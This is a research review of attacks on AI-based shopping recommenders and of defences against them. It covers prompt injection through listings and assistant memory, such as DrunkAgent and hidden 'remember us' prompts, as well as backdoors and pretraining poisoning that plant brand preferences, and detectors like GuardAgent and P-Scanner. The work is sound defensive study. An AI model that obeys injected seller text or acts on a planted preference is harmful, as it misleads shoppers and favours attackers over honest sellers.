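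Paeng attributes the drop to safety training, but the Claude and GPT models differ in many other ways, and Haiku, which also had safety training, showed almost no change. The effect also varied by brand. With both kinds of manipulation, Opus's recommendations of Apple's earbuds fell from 76% of trials to 42%. Its recommendations of Samsung's fell from 34% to 20%, which could be due to chance. If the effect occurs on live systems, a seller could sabotage a competitor by getting a manipulated document about that competitor into the collection.

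DrunkAgent, Yang and colleagues' attack on agent memories, combines promotional text with instructions that stop the recommender from updating what it has stored about the item. The researchers prepared the text on Llama 3 and attacked recommenders built on GPT-3.5, each of which ranked ten items for about 100 users. On the basic version, the promoted item ranked first for 40% of users in CDs, 24% in office products and 23% in musical instruments. The unedited items ranked first for 3% to 5% of users, and random ordering would give 10%.

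The attack tended to succeed completely or not at all. In musical instruments, the item ranked first for 23% of users and in the top three for 24%, while random ordering would put it in the top three for 30%. The attack still worked when Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 paraphrase the descriptions as a defence. But GPT-3.5 is an old model, and Paeng's results suggest that some later models would rank an item with such instructions lower.

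Yang and colleagues describe DrunkAgent as transferable regardless of the dataset. They mean that the attack worked in three Amazon categories, not that a description prepared for one category worked in another. In each category, the attacker used popular items from that category.

### Evidence from live assistants

No one appears to have published a controlled measurement of how much a seller's listing text can raise a product's exposure on a live shopping assistant. The security company Tenable reports in *Amazon Rufus AI* that it manipulated Amazon's assistant into promoting Pepsi over Coca-Cola. This shows that a live assistant can be steered, but not how many customers a seller could reach.

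A Columbia University study tested Amazon's and Walmart's assistants in 2026. According to HotHardware, the assistants did not warn shoppers about false "Made in USA" claims in product titles, even when the listing's specifications gave a foreign origin. False seller text can therefore reach customers without a warning. The study audited warnings, so it does not show whether the false claims also improved a product's ranking.

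There is better evidence that companies are trying to influence AI recommendations. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts with which 31 companies tried to make AI assistants remember them as trusted sources. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. All were real businesses, and free tools made the method easy to copy. Microsoft reports that success varied by assistant and over time, but gives no rates. The method differs from editing a listing because it depends on a user clicking a link that writes to the assistant's memory.

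Simulations address the question more directly. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had language models choose between two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with the same price, ratings and specifications. One listing also made a standard marketing claim, such as high sales or expert approval. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six kinds of claim each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel that advantage ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

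A seller needs neither queries nor customer data to make such a claim. However, the products were otherwise so alike that few other differences could affect the recommendation, and the claim's effect differed between models. Praise in product titles had not helped on Recformer. Buecheler and colleagues also cite earlier work in which crafted web pages made live search assistants promote one seller's products. Recommendation rates fell for all products as more sellers did the same, so the benefit was not stable.

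Another simulation illustrates how feedback helps an attacker. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026), an automated attacker edits web content about a business and checks how a language model's recommendations change. In one run, a heavier edit removed the business from the list. The attacker then went back to an earlier version, which put the business first. Without feedback, the attacker would have left the failed edit in place. The paper cautions that replaying a fixed set of pages is not equivalent to a live search service.

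### Preparing on one domain and attacking another

None of these experiments tests the central claim that an attacker can study customers in one domain and use the results in another. A test would need two domains, A and B, with no users or items in common, preferably from different companies, since Amazon's categories resemble each other in ways that have little to do with their products. The attacker would get A's interaction data and the text of the item to promote in B.

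Two other factors need to vary: whether the attacker's model has the same backbone as the victim, and whether the victim has trained on B's data. The table lists the closest existing evidence for each combination.

| | Victim not trained on B | Victim fine-tuned on B |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | Word edits on Recformer, prepared with B's own customers | C3H on VIP5, which shares only some public components with the attacker's encoders |
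| Different backbone | C3H on Qwen2-VL, prepared without customer data | Titles moved from Recformer to TALLRec and CoLLM, prepared with B's own customers |

None of the four used customer data from another domain. In each combination, researchers should compare five versions of every target listing:

1. the original;
2. a version with the same number of arbitrary changes;
3. an edit planned with an encoder but no customer data;
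4. an edit planned with A's customers;
5. an edit planned with B's customers.

The arbitrary changes guard against the problem in the MicroLens results, where almost everything the researchers tried raised exposure. If E stands for the exposure rate of a version, the share of the benefit that carries over from A is

R = (E_A − E_arbitrary) / (E_B − E_arbitrary)

Suppose the arbitrary changes give an exposure rate of 0.03, the edit planned on A gives 0.07 and the edit planned on B gives 0.11. Then R = 0.04/0.08 = 0.5, and A's customers were half as useful as B's. If the edit planned without customer data also reaches 0.07, the attacker learned nothing useful from A and the benefit came from the encoder. Repeating the test with several source domains would show whether R rises with the cosine between each domain's mean user vector and B's, as the mean-vector formula suggests.

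The researchers should pick far more than nine targets at random and measure them on the full catalogue. If the effect of an edit varies between items with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is only a guess, detecting an average difference of 0.02 takes about 200 items. Nine items could reveal only differences of roughly 0.09 or more.

When a victim model ranks a written list of candidates, the order of the list can matter as much as its content. *Ranked by Position* (2026) describes an attack that tries up to 50 orderings and keeps the best one. On MovieLens, reordering alone moved 12% of the items labelled as irrelevant into the top five. Every version of a listing should therefore appear in the same positions, among the same competitors.

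A high R against an untrained victim with a different backbone would be the most worrying result, since the attacker wouldn't need to know the platform's model or its customers. If R is high only when the backbones match, a platform could protect itself partly by keeping its choice of model secret. If the edits planned on A stop working once the victim has trained on B, the danger is greatest in a platform's first weeks. Researchers could run the whole experiment on public datasets and downloadable models, without attacking a live shop.

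## Whether backdoors in pretrained recommenders reach new platforms

In the attacks described so far, the attacker targets a model that someone else trained. The supplier of a pretrained recommender can instead train it to favour certain items, publish it and wait for platforms to adopt it. The supplier does not need a platform's customer records or outputs, because the planted preference, or backdoor, is already in the model's weights.

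*Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a backdoor can get into a model. A dishonest provider can train it in from the start, a third party can add it to a clean public model and upload the result, or someone can slip poisoned data into an honest provider's training set. The paper studies image classifiers, but all three routes also exist for recommenders. It points out that people who rely on pretrained models often have only enough computing power to adjust the last few layers, while many defences require training the whole network or having data known to be clean. A new shop that uses a recommender zero-shot is an extreme case, since it does no training at all.

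### A preference planted in pretraining

*Attacking Pre-trained Recommendation* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack on a recommender through the model's provider. The provider trains a model on its own users' histories, and a platform with different users adopts it. Neither side sees the other's data. The platform can use the model directly, fine-tune it or prompt-tune it. In prompt-tuning, the platform freezes the model and trains only a small network that produces a few vectors to put in front of each user's history.

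Wu and colleagues used two shopping datasets, CIKM and AliEC, each with more than 100,000 items. They assigned the provider the more active users and the platform those with fewer than ten clicks. On CIKM, this gave the provider 2 million clicks and the platform 200,000. On AliEC, the provider had 8.9 million and the platform 30,000.

The provider picked 300 target items at random to promote. In some of the training histories, it replaced the item the user had clicked next with a target item from the same product category. It left the rest of each history unchanged, so the model still learned how people shop.

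The table shows how often the average target item reached a user's top 5. The last two rows come from a version of the attack that favoured the targets only for one group of users.

| Users | Clean model | Attacked model, used directly | Attacked model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIKM, everyone | 0.002 | 0.649 | 0.456 |
| AliEC, everyone | 0.010 | 0.789 | 0.639 |
| CIKM, men | 0.002 | 0.755 | 0.033 |
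| AliEC, aged 20 to 30 | 0.009 | 0.272 | 0.272 |

These figures must be percentages of users rather than fractions, because other entries in the paper's tables exceed 1. With 300 targets and five places in each user's list, the average target can be recommended to at most 5/300 = 1.67% of users, which is consistent with the paper's highest top-5 figure of 1.649.

The exposure of 0.649% applies to each of the 300 target items. Together they took 300 × 0.00649 = 1.9 of the five places on the average CIKM user's list, although they made up 0.2% of the catalogue. Fine-tuning reduced this to 1.4 places. With the clean model, only about one list in 170 would contain a target item.

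A platform might still be pleased with the attacked model, because Wu and colleagues report that it was six to eight times as accurate as a model trained only on the platform's own data. Without two in five places wasted, the clean pretrained model would probably have been more accurate still, but the platform never receives the clean model and so can't compare the two.

Fine-tuning protected platforms unevenly. In the tests on all users, it removed 30% of the targets' exposure on CIKM and 19% on AliEC. In the tests on one group, it removed 96% on CIKM and nothing on AliEC. Fine-tuning may have removed less on AliEC partly because that platform had far less data to overwrite what the model had learned. But this does not explain why it removed almost all of the exposure in one CIKM test and only 30% in the other, and Wu and colleagues offer no explanation. They also fine-tuned at a tenth of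 the pretraining learning rate, so a platform that used a higher rate might remove more. Fine-tuning also only partly countered the edited titles that Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried on Recformer.

### Rehearsing the platform's tuning

A provider that wants to reach only men, or only people in their twenties, can exploit prompt-tuning. The prompts are extra vectors computed from a user's profile, so they give the frozen model information about the user's age or gender. The attack is difficult because the platform trains the prompts on private data. Wu and colleagues found that training the model and the prompts together did not work if the platform then trained its own prompts.

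Their solution was for the provider to simulate the platform's prompt tuning. The provider first trains a clean model and prompt-tunes it on its own users. It then plants the preference in the model while holding these stand-in prompts fixed. If the platform's prompts are similar, they will activate the preference for the same group. The stand-in prompts serve the same purpose as a surrogate model in other attacks, but the provider builds them without querying the platform.

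The next table compares target users with everyone else, again as the percentage who had the average target item in their top 5.

| Attack | CIKM, men | CIKM, others | AliEC, aged 20 to 30 | AliEC, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered histories only, no prompts | 0.755 | 0.234 | 0.272 | 0.114 |
| Provider supplies the prompts | 1.437 | 0.072 | 1.649 | 0.033 |
| Platform trains its own prompts | 0.725 | 0.064 | 0.597 | 0.055 |

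The rehearsal made the attack more effective. When the platform trained its own prompts, target users were about eleven times as likely as other users to see a target item, compared with two to three times for the attack without prompts. Prompt-tuning leaves the supplier's model weights unchanged, so it cannot overwrite the preference.

When the provider also supplied the prompts, the targets took 4.9 of the five places for AliEC users in their twenties. Anyone who looked at a few of those lists would notice that the same 300 products filled them. To avoid notice, a real provider would have to settle for a weaker preference or fewer items. Wu and colleagues did not measure how the attack performs at a strength that a platform might overlook.

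### Searching for the promoted items

Platforms usually look for manipulation in their interaction data, but here the altered data stay with the provider. Wu and colleagues therefore proposed that the platform train its own recommender and compare it with the pretrained model. For each model, the platform measures how often each item reaches the top 5, 10, 50 and 100. It then subtracts one set of rates from the other and uses K-means clustering to divide the items into two groups. Items that the pretrained model favours unusually strongly should form one of the groups.

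The method worked best on the CIKM attack aimed at all users, where it found 40% of the target items, or about 120 of the 300. About 44% of the items it flagged were not targets. It found 16% of the targets in the equivalent AliEC attack. It found only 4% of the targets in the rehearsed attack on CIKM and none on AliEC.

Even the best result is surprisingly poor, given that the targets took up nearly two-fifths of the places in users' lists. One possible reason is that a minority of the targets gained most of the exposure and the rest changed little. Another is that a good pretrained model will disagree with a weak local one about many items, which is why the platform adopts it. A shop that has just opened also can't make the comparison, because it has no data to train its own model.

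### One shop split in two

Wu and colleagues used SASRec, an ID-based recommender, and gave the provider and the platform the same set of items. They argue that this is realistic for films, books and music, where many services offer the same titles, and that future pretrained models may cover nearly all items. But in their experiment the provider's and platform's data came from one dataset, and the platform's users differed from the provider's mainly in being less active.

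The experiment is therefore good evidence that a planted preference can reach customers whose data the supplier has never seen. It provides no evidence that the preference can reach a shop with different products, because the backdoor is tied to 300 item numbers that do not carry over to another catalogue.

A text-based recommender removes this obstacle, because a supplier can tie the preference to something in the text. Suppose the supplier of the outdoor-gear model, who knows nothing about the bookshop's customers, trains its encoder to place any text with a certain mark, called a trigger, at (1, 1). The publisher of the pastry cookbook adds the trigger to its listing in the bookshop. For the mountain reader at (0.7, 0.2), the cookbook now scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.90, ahead of the alpinist's memoir at 0.65. For the customer at (0.1, 0.1), who buys only pastry books, it scores 0.20,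 ahead of the canoe guide at 0.11.

Now suppose a beach-holiday site adopts the same model. Its average customer is at (−0.3, 0.4), and one of its hotels is at (−0.5, 0.6). A listing with the trigger still lands at (1, 1), but scores only −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.10 for that customer, while the hotel scores 0.15 + 0.24 = 0.39. The backdoor still moves the listing's vector on the new platform, but it doesn't promote the listing above the hotel. To be useful to an attacker, the trigger must still move the item's vector, and the new position must score higher than competing items for the new platform's customers.

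### BadRec and its defence

The closest experiment on text-based recommenders is BadRec, from *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025). The attacker puts a trigger in the titles of some items and has fake users interact with those items. When the platform trains its language-model recommender on these interactions, the model learns to recommend items whose titles contain the trigger. Poisoning 1% of the training set was enough to give the attack a success rate close to 100%.

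In the test, the researchers added the trigger to randomly chosen items from the catalogue. The model had therefore learned to respond to the trigger whatever the product, as an attacker would need on a platform with different items. But the test items came from the catalogue on which the model had trained, and BadRec poisons the victim's own training set. The attacker must already be active on the target platform, and the platform must train on its own interaction data, which a platform using zero-shot transfer does not do.

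The same paper proposes a defence, P-Scanner, in which a language model flags item titles that seem to contain a trigger. A second language model generates varied triggers to train it. The researchers trained P-Scanner on Netflix titles and tested it on three other datasets, so the defence has worked in domains it was not trained on, but nobody has tested the attack across domains in the same way. P-Scanner was not reliable against triggers that were whole words, with which the attack still succeeded in up to 52% of cases. These triggers are hard to detect because an ordinary word can belong in a title, which also made it difficult to correct edited titles on Recformer.

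In their survey, Wang, Cui and colleagues list protection against backdoors triggered by item descriptions among the problems that researchers still need to solve.

### Backdoors in the encoder

A supplier might be able to plant a backdoor without touching the recommender, because many text-based recommenders start from a public encoder. In *Apple of Sodom*, Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022) acted as a third party who improves a public model and shares it with a backdoor inside. They trained BERT to give any sentence containing a trigger the vector of a sentence they had chosen. Users of the model then trained small classifiers on top of it for six other tasks that the attackers knew nothing about. The trigger produced the intended label in 91.2% of cases on average, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary text.

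In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show that a trigger can almost completely override a text's content. Adding the trigger words to a text barely changed its vector in a clean BERT model, where the cosine between the two versions was 0.97. In a model with a backdoor, that cosine was 0.08, and two different texts that both contained the trigger had a cosine of 0.99. In a recommender with such an encoder, a tent and a saucepan would have almost the same vector if both their descriptions contained the trigger.

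Backdoors of this kind can survive fine-tuning on tasks that the attacker did not anticipate. They survive even more easily in a recommender such as ATLAS, since its encoder stays frozen. However, the layers above the encoder have not been trained on texts with the trigger, so the attacker cannot be sure where they will map the resulting vector. The rounding in ATLAS might also move the vector somewhere the attacker did not intend.

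The 91.2% success rate is little evidence of how well a backdoor would promote an item in a recommender. A classifier chooses between a few labels, so the attack succeeds if the vector lands anywhere on the right side of a boundary. An item in a recommender has to outscore thousands of others for a particular customer.

Research on search systems comes closer to that problem. Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, poisoned the training data of a system that ranks Wikipedia passages by the dot product of text vectors. The trigger was ordinary grammatical mistakes, and the system learned to match queries containing them with passages containing them. It then ranked the attacker's passages highly for queries with mistakes, even though those passages were unrelated to the query and had not appeared in training. The attacker's passages made up 0.048% of the collection, or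 about 10,000 of 21 million passages. Like BadRec, the attack poisoned the victim's own training data.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues also built a detector, which searches a suspicious model for words that make unrelated texts converge on one vector. It needs access to the weights and a small amount of clean text, but no data from the attacker. In tests on 15 language models, it found at least 98.3% of the backdoors. A shop with no sales could run this check before adopting an encoder.

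### A preference for a brand

A detector that searches for triggers will not find a preference that works without one. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted such preferences in chat models with up to 7 billion parameters. They invented conversations in which an assistant always preferred one product to a rival, and added them to the pretraining text. These and similar conversations made up 0.1% of the text. After the usual further training to make them helpful and harmless, the models still tended to favour the promoted products when asked questions that had not appeared in the poisoned text.

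Poisoning 0.1% of a training set takes a billion tokens for every trillion. Zhang, Rando and colleagues consider this feasible because an attacker who carefully timed edits to Wikipedia could affect about 0.27% of the data behind OLMo, the open model they copied. They found that a cruder attack, which made models produce gibberish, persisted when only 0.001% of the text was poisoned. They did not test attacks on product preferences at such low rates.

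A learned brand preference may be the most direct route to a platform with different items, because a brand has the same name in every shop. If a language model has learned to prefer one maker of printers, a shop that uses it to rank products might favor that maker too, even for a printer released after the model's training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues had their models compare two named products in answer to a general question, without a purchase history, but did not test ranking. A recommender that also uses the customer's past purchases or sales data would weaken the preference's effect by an unknown amount.

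### A related test on graphs

Researchers have moved backdoors between domains in another kind of model, the graph foundation model. It learns from networks, such as papers that cite each other, and then classifies the members of a network from a different domain. In *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed an attack for someone who controls pretraining but knows nothing about the domain where the model will be used. They report that it outperformed earlier methods on three graph foundation models.

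According to Luo and colleagues, an earlier attack, CrossBA, could make a model in a new domain treat all marked inputs alike, but the attacker could not choose which label they received. The beach-holiday site had the same problem, since the trigger worked but the item still went unseen. Luo and colleagues instead prepare several triggers, each tied to a different region of the model's vector space, and the attacker finds the useful one with a few trial queries on the target. For online shops, they suggest using fake accounts to watch the recommendations. At this last step, the supplier therefore loses the advantage of not needing the target's outputs.

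It is also debatable whether this is a backdoor in the usual sense, because Luo and colleagues leave the pretrained model's weights unchanged. They train a separate trigger generator to exploit weaknesses the model already has. An outsider who downloaded the model could presumably do something similar, in which case checking the supplier's honesty would not help the platform.

### The untested step

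No published experiment appears to have planted a backdoor in a text-based recommender and then used the model on a platform with entirely different items, although the parts of such an attack have worked separately.

To test the whole attack, researchers could train two copies of a recommender such as UniSRec on the same source domains, one with a backdoor and one without, and apply both to a target domain that shares no users, items or company with the sources. They would rank each test listing with and without the trigger. If E is the exposure rate, the effect of the backdoor is

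D = (E_backdoor, trigger − E_backdoor, no trigger) − (E_clean, trigger − E_clean, no trigger)

Subtracting the second bracket removes the effect the trigger has merely as an edit to the text. Suppose the trigger raises exposure from 0.02 to 0.12 in the backdoored model and from 0.02 to 0.03 in the clean one. Then D = 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09, so the backdoor accounts for nine-tenths of the backdoored model's gain.

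If D were clearly above zero in several unrelated target domains, with the model used exactly as supplied, this would establish that backdoors can survive zero-shot transfer. The backdoored model would also have to be about as accurate on the target as the clean copy, or platforms would have little reason to choose it. Repeating the test after fine-tuning and prompt-tuning would show how well the backdoor persists. Researchers should train several copies of each model, since fine-tuning had such uneven effects on the attacks by Wu and colleagues.

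If D is close to zero, checking the items' vectors would help explain why. If the trigger no longer moves the vectors, it has not survived the change of domain. If it moves them as planned but the items are still not shown, the supplier has misjudged what the new customers want, and a few queries to the platform might be enough to correct the mistake.

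## Whether defences can keep transfer and remove the weakness

A platform that adopts a zero-shot recommender because it has no sales data is poorly equipped to defend it. Fine-tuning makes manipulated listings less effective, but it requires purchase data from the platform's own customers. Detecting manipulated listings usually requires examples of both those and honest ones. At launch, the platform has only its catalogue text, downloadable models and public data from elsewhere.

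A platform can't make its recommender ignore product text, because transfer depends on the text. A useful defence has to block manipulative wording while keeping the wording that distinguishes one product from another.

### How GuardAgent judges a listing

*GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2027) describes a detector that develops written rules for recognising manipulated listings. Several of these researchers also created DrunkAgent, the attack on recommenders' memories.

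1. A language model writes a first set of rules from a description of what attackers want. The rules cover features such as exaggerated claims.
2. GPT-3.5 receives pairs of titles, one honest and one manipulated. It uses the rules to pick the manipulated title and gives its reasons.
3. After three mistakes, GPT-5 compares the titles in each failed pair. It looks for features of the honest titles that caused false alarms and features of the manipulated titles that GPT-3.5 missed. It then revises the rules, and adds new ones only if revision is not enough.
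4. A short-term memory holds the latest rules. A long-term memory accumulates past titles with their correct labels, the reasons given and earlier rules.
5. To judge a new listing, an encoder finds the three most similar titles in the long-term memory. GPT-5 receives these titles with their labels, along with the current rules, and answers yes or no with an explanation.

Yang, Xu and colleagues tested GuardAgent on musical instruments from Amazon and businesses from Yelp. They used the six title-editing methods that Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried on Recformer, and kept only edits that had raised an item's ranking. GuardAgent developed its rules on 70% of the data, and the researchers tested it on the rest.

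| Detector | Labelled listings needed | Amazon: attacks caught | Amazon: false alarms | Yelp: attacks caught | Yelp: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable wording | Honest ones only | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Language model, no rules | None | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| Language model, fixed rules | None | 75% | 8% | 48% | 0% |
| Language model, similar examples | Both kinds | 79% | 5% | 65% | 4% |
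| GuardAgent | Both kinds | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

GuardAgent caught the most attacks, but the results for fixed rules are more relevant to a new platform because the rules need no labelled listings. The rules caught three-quarters of the attacks on Amazon and about half on Yelp. A platform could create its own labelled pairs by running published attacks on its catalogue, but it would need customers' histories to find out which edits raise an item's ranking.

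GuardAgent did worst on attacks that replace words, especially on Yelp, where business names vary more than product titles. GPT-3.5's corrections also left most of the effect of these attacks, so combining the two defences would probably not protect against them much better.

After developing its rules on the six title attacks, GuardAgent also caught every description from an unfamiliar attack, DrunkAgent, with almost no false alarms. DrunkAgent's text is easy to recognise, though, because it contains explicit commands and conspicuous formatting. The result is therefore weak evidence that GuardAgent would catch fluent text such as TextSimu's or inconspicuous edits such as C3H's.

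Yang, Xu and colleagues report no test of GuardAgent in a new domain, so rules learned from guitar listings may not work on book listings. P-Scanner did work in new domains, but it checks only for backdoor triggers.

### Cleaning customers' histories

Sellers can also influence a recommender through customers' histories, for example with clickbait that people open without wanting the product. Ning, Fan and Li (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation*, propose RETURN, which uses other customers' histories to find items that don't belong. It gives each item *i* in a history the score

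Aᵢ = Σⱼ (times *i* and *j* appear this far apart) / (times *i* appears this far from any item)

where *j* runs over the other items in the history. Suppose a customer bought a tent, a sleeping bag and a necktie, in that order. In other customers' histories, 20% of the items next to a tent are sleeping bags, and neckties never appear with either product. The tent scores 0.2 and the necktie scores 0.

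RETURN deletes items that score 0 and replaces other low-scoring items with ones that often appear with the rest of the history. It does this ten times, varying how many items it changes, and takes a vote among the resulting recommendations.

Ning and colleagues tested it with an attack called CheatAgent, which inserted three items into each user's history to make P5's recommendations worse. The table gives hit rates at 5.

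| Dataset | Clean history | Attacked | Attacked, with RETURN | Clean, with RETURN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.212 | 0.065 | 0.138 | 0.168 |
| LastFM | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.027 | 0.038 |
| Taobao | 0.142 | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.101 |

RETURN recovered about half of the lost accuracy in each case. Ning and colleagues say it almost maintains accuracy for users with clean histories, but on MovieLens it reduced those users' hits by 21%. At these rates, RETURN would improve the average on MovieLens only if more than 37% of users had contaminated histories. The Taobao result for clean histories is probably an error, because it is lower than the result under attack and matches the paper's figures under attack for a version without voting on all four accuracy measures.

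The bigger problem for a new shop is where to get other customers' histories. Ning and colleagues describe these histories as an external database and point to public data from Amazon, Yelp and Steam, but in their experiments the database was the platform's own training set. RETURN counts particular items, so another shop's histories would help only where the two catalogues overlap. A version that compared items by their text might use outside data.

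Even a moderate shortage of data seems to weaken RETURN. When Ning and colleagues deleted 15% of the items in the LastFM database, the hit rate under attack fell from 0.027 to 0.017, close to the 0.014 without any defence. The published rates suggest about 1,090 test users, so hits fell from 29 to 18. RETURN also does not protect against edited listings, because it examines which items are in a history, not how sellers describe them.

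### Training on worst-case changes

In adversarial training, a recommender learns from manipulated items as well as ordinary ones. Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Band Together*, apply this to VBPR and MMGCN, two models that combine item IDs with text and images. Each training step first searches for the small changes to the items' text and image vectors that would do most damage to the ranking. It then adjusts the model's weights Θ to reduce

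L = L_clean + λ L_changed + β‖Θ‖

Here *L_clean* is the ranking loss on the original vectors and *L_changed* is the loss on the altered ones. The last term keeps the weights small. A platform can't know which item a seller will promote, so the method treats every item as a possible target. It also favours text and image changes that push an item in the same direction, since changes that appeal to different customers partly cancel out.

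Xian and colleagues limited each change to 10% of the vector's length. With full access to the model, they then attacked 100 unpopular items in each of three Amazon categories. The table shows the average share of users whose top 50 recommendations included the target item. Without an attack, this share was between 0.01% and 0.67%.

| Category and model | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training | Loss of recall@10 on clean data |
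|---|---|---|---|
| Baby products, VBPR | 4.14% | 1.54% | 5% |
| Baby products, MMGCN | 3.42% | 0.52% | 17% |
| Sports, VBPR | 7.28% | 0.03% | 13% |
| Sports, MMGCN | 0.58% | 0.04% | 18% |
| Clothing, VBPR | 1.44% | 0.04% | 13% |
| Clothing, MMGCN | 9.13% | 0.03% | 8% |

These are the largest reductions in exposure from any of these defences, but they hold only for changes about as large as those used in training. When Xian and colleagues trained VBPR on sports products with changes of 2.5%, an attack with changes of 10% still raised exposure about 140-fold.

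Edits to real titles probably move the vectors much further than 10%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.816 between the original beauty titles and TextFooler's versions. The distance between two vectors of length 1 with cosine *c* is √(2 − 2c), so this corresponds to a distance of 61% of the vector's length. The comparison is rough because the two papers may use different encoders. Still, a recommender that learned to ignore changes of that size would probably also ignore many of the real product differences that zero-shot transfer depends on.

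VBPR and MMGCN can also compensate for unreliable text by relying more on item IDs, which a zero-shot recommender can't do. Their adversarial training used the platform's own interaction data. A supplier could instead run adversarial training on the source domains before releasing a model, so a new platform would need no interaction data. Xian and colleagues did not test whether such training would still protect the model in a new domain.

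### Comparing four choices

The table compares four simpler defences.

| Defence | Effect on attacks | Ordinary accuracy | Use on a new platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting or normalising text | Removed 92% of DeepWordBug's gain on beauty products, but 35% of TextFooler's | At most 5% below the level before the attack | Yes, without any platform data |
| Outlier filters | Caught 1% to 2% of title attacks and did not reduce C3H's exposure | Reject 1% to 10% of honest listings | Yes, with catalogue text to set the threshold |
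| Adding item IDs and interaction signals | Ranged from strong protection to none | Co-purchases raised CoRRe's hits by 9% to 76% | Not on opening day, because it needs purchases |
| Fine-tuning | Cut TextFooler's gain on beauty products from sixfold to fourfold | Raised ATLAS's hits from 64 to 236 users in 10,000 | No, because it needs purchases and ends zero-shot use |

Rewriting is the only defence that works on opening day and has a substantial effect. The two defences that need purchase data also improve accuracy, so a platform has good reason to adopt them as soon as it can.

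IDs and interaction signals protect a recommender only if it relies on them heavily. FDSA's rankings barely moved when Oh and colleagues rewrote book descriptions, but HybridMF, which also learns from ratings, was the easiest model in the experiment to manipulate. With full access, the attack raised the target books' share of HybridMF's top-20 places from 11% to 56%.

A platform that starts learning from its own interaction data also becomes vulnerable to fake accounts, which can make an edited listing more effective. When Wang, Gao and colleagues combined TextSimu with fake users, the target beauty products reached 7.9% of UniSRec's users instead of 5.1%. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that most of the text attacks they tested became stronger when the recommender's fine-tuning data included fake users.

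A language model might help protect the first round of fine-tuning. In their survey, Wang, Cui and colleagues describe LoRec, a method in which a language model estimates how likely each user is to be fraudulent, and training then gives suspicious users less weight. They credit the language model's general knowledge with making LoRec better at recognising unfamiliar attacks, which would suit a platform with no record of past fraud.

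### Honest sellers who improve their listings

Like an attacker, a seller who adds a missing detail or replaces a clumsy title hopes to rank higher. Some such edits are labelled as attacks in GuardAgent's training data, because one of its six attack methods has a chatbot make a title more attractive. The researchers kept only edits that had raised an item's ranking, so if two sellers polished their titles in the same way, only the one whose ranking rose would count as an attacker.

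The size of a change doesn't separate the two groups either. GPT-3.5's polished beauty titles had an average cosine similarity of 0.822 with the originals, which corresponds to a distance of 0.60, close to TextFooler's 0.61.

RewriteDetection, which Wang, Gao and colleagues designed to catch TextSimu, has a related problem. It splits a listing's text in two and has a small language model, Gemma-2B, write several new versions of the second half. The listing's score is

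S = S_text + β S_rank

*S_text* measures how many short runs of words the real second half shares with the generated ones. A high value suggests that a language model wrote the listing, since these models tend to continue the same text in similar ways. *S_rank* measures how much the number of recommendations changes when a generated version replaces the real text, and β sets its weight. The platform flags any listing that scores above 0.1.

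In three Amazon categories, RewriteDetection caught 93% to 96% of the listings manipulated by TextSimu, and 93% to 95% of the listings it flagged had been manipulated. Language models not trained on examples of the attack caught only 63% to 68%.

But *S_rank* requires customers' histories. A new shop has none, so it can use only *S_text*, which detects AI-written text whether or not it is manipulative. The honest listings in the experiment came from Amazon data collected before sellers had chatbots, so they are easier to tell apart from the manipulated ones than honest listings would be today. *S_rank* also ignores the direction of the change, so a seller whose own wording made a product less visible could score as high as one whose wording made it more visible.

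False alarms matter more on a real platform than in GuardAgent's tests, where half of the titles were manipulated. Suppose a shop has 10,000 listings and 100 of them are manipulated. At its detection and false-alarm rates on Amazon data, GuardAgent would catch 88 of the manipulated listings and flag 297 honest ones, so 77% of the flagged listings would be honest. Yang, Xu and colleagues recommend human review before a platform takes serious action, which in this example would mean reviewing 385 listings.

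Customers' behaviour after an edit may be more informative than the wording. Suppose an edit raises a product's viewers from 50 to 200, and 4% of viewers bought it before. If about 4% still do, the new audience wants the product. If only 1% do, the edit mostly reached people who don't want it. This check treats honest sellers more fairly, but a platform needs many views per item to tell 4% from 1%, and a new platform has few.

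### Measuring accuracy and exposure together

None of these defences has results for both zero-shot accuracy and exposure under an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and searches for edits that get past it. Xian and colleagues gave their attacker full access to the model, but the attacker altered vectors instead of writing text, and the model had been trained on the target domain.

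To measure both, researchers could take one frozen recommender and several domains on which neither it nor the defence has trained. If A is the recommender's accuracy on clean listings, the share of transfer that survives the defence is

T = (A_defended − A_chance) / (A_undefended − A_chance)

where A_chance is the accuracy of random ranking. If G is the rise in exposure that an attacker achieves, the share of the weakness that remains is

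W = G_defended / G_undefended

The attacker should prepare separate edits for the defended and undefended versions, with the same number of queries for each. If the defence lowers the hit rate from 0.060 to 0.055 and random ranking would give 0.010, the share of transfer kept is T = 0.045/0.050 = 0.9. If the best edits raise exposure by 0.025 without the defence and by 0.005 with it, the share of the weakness remaining is W = 0.005/0.025 = 0.2, so the defence would remove four-fifths of the weakness.

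Reporting only one of these numbers can mislead. A recommender that ignored text would have a perfect W of 0, but its T would also be 0. Researchers should also calculate the equivalent of W for truthful improvements by real sellers. This value should stay close to 1. Repeating all three measurements after the platform's first 100, 1,000 and 10,000 purchases would show when fine-tuning becomes the better choice.

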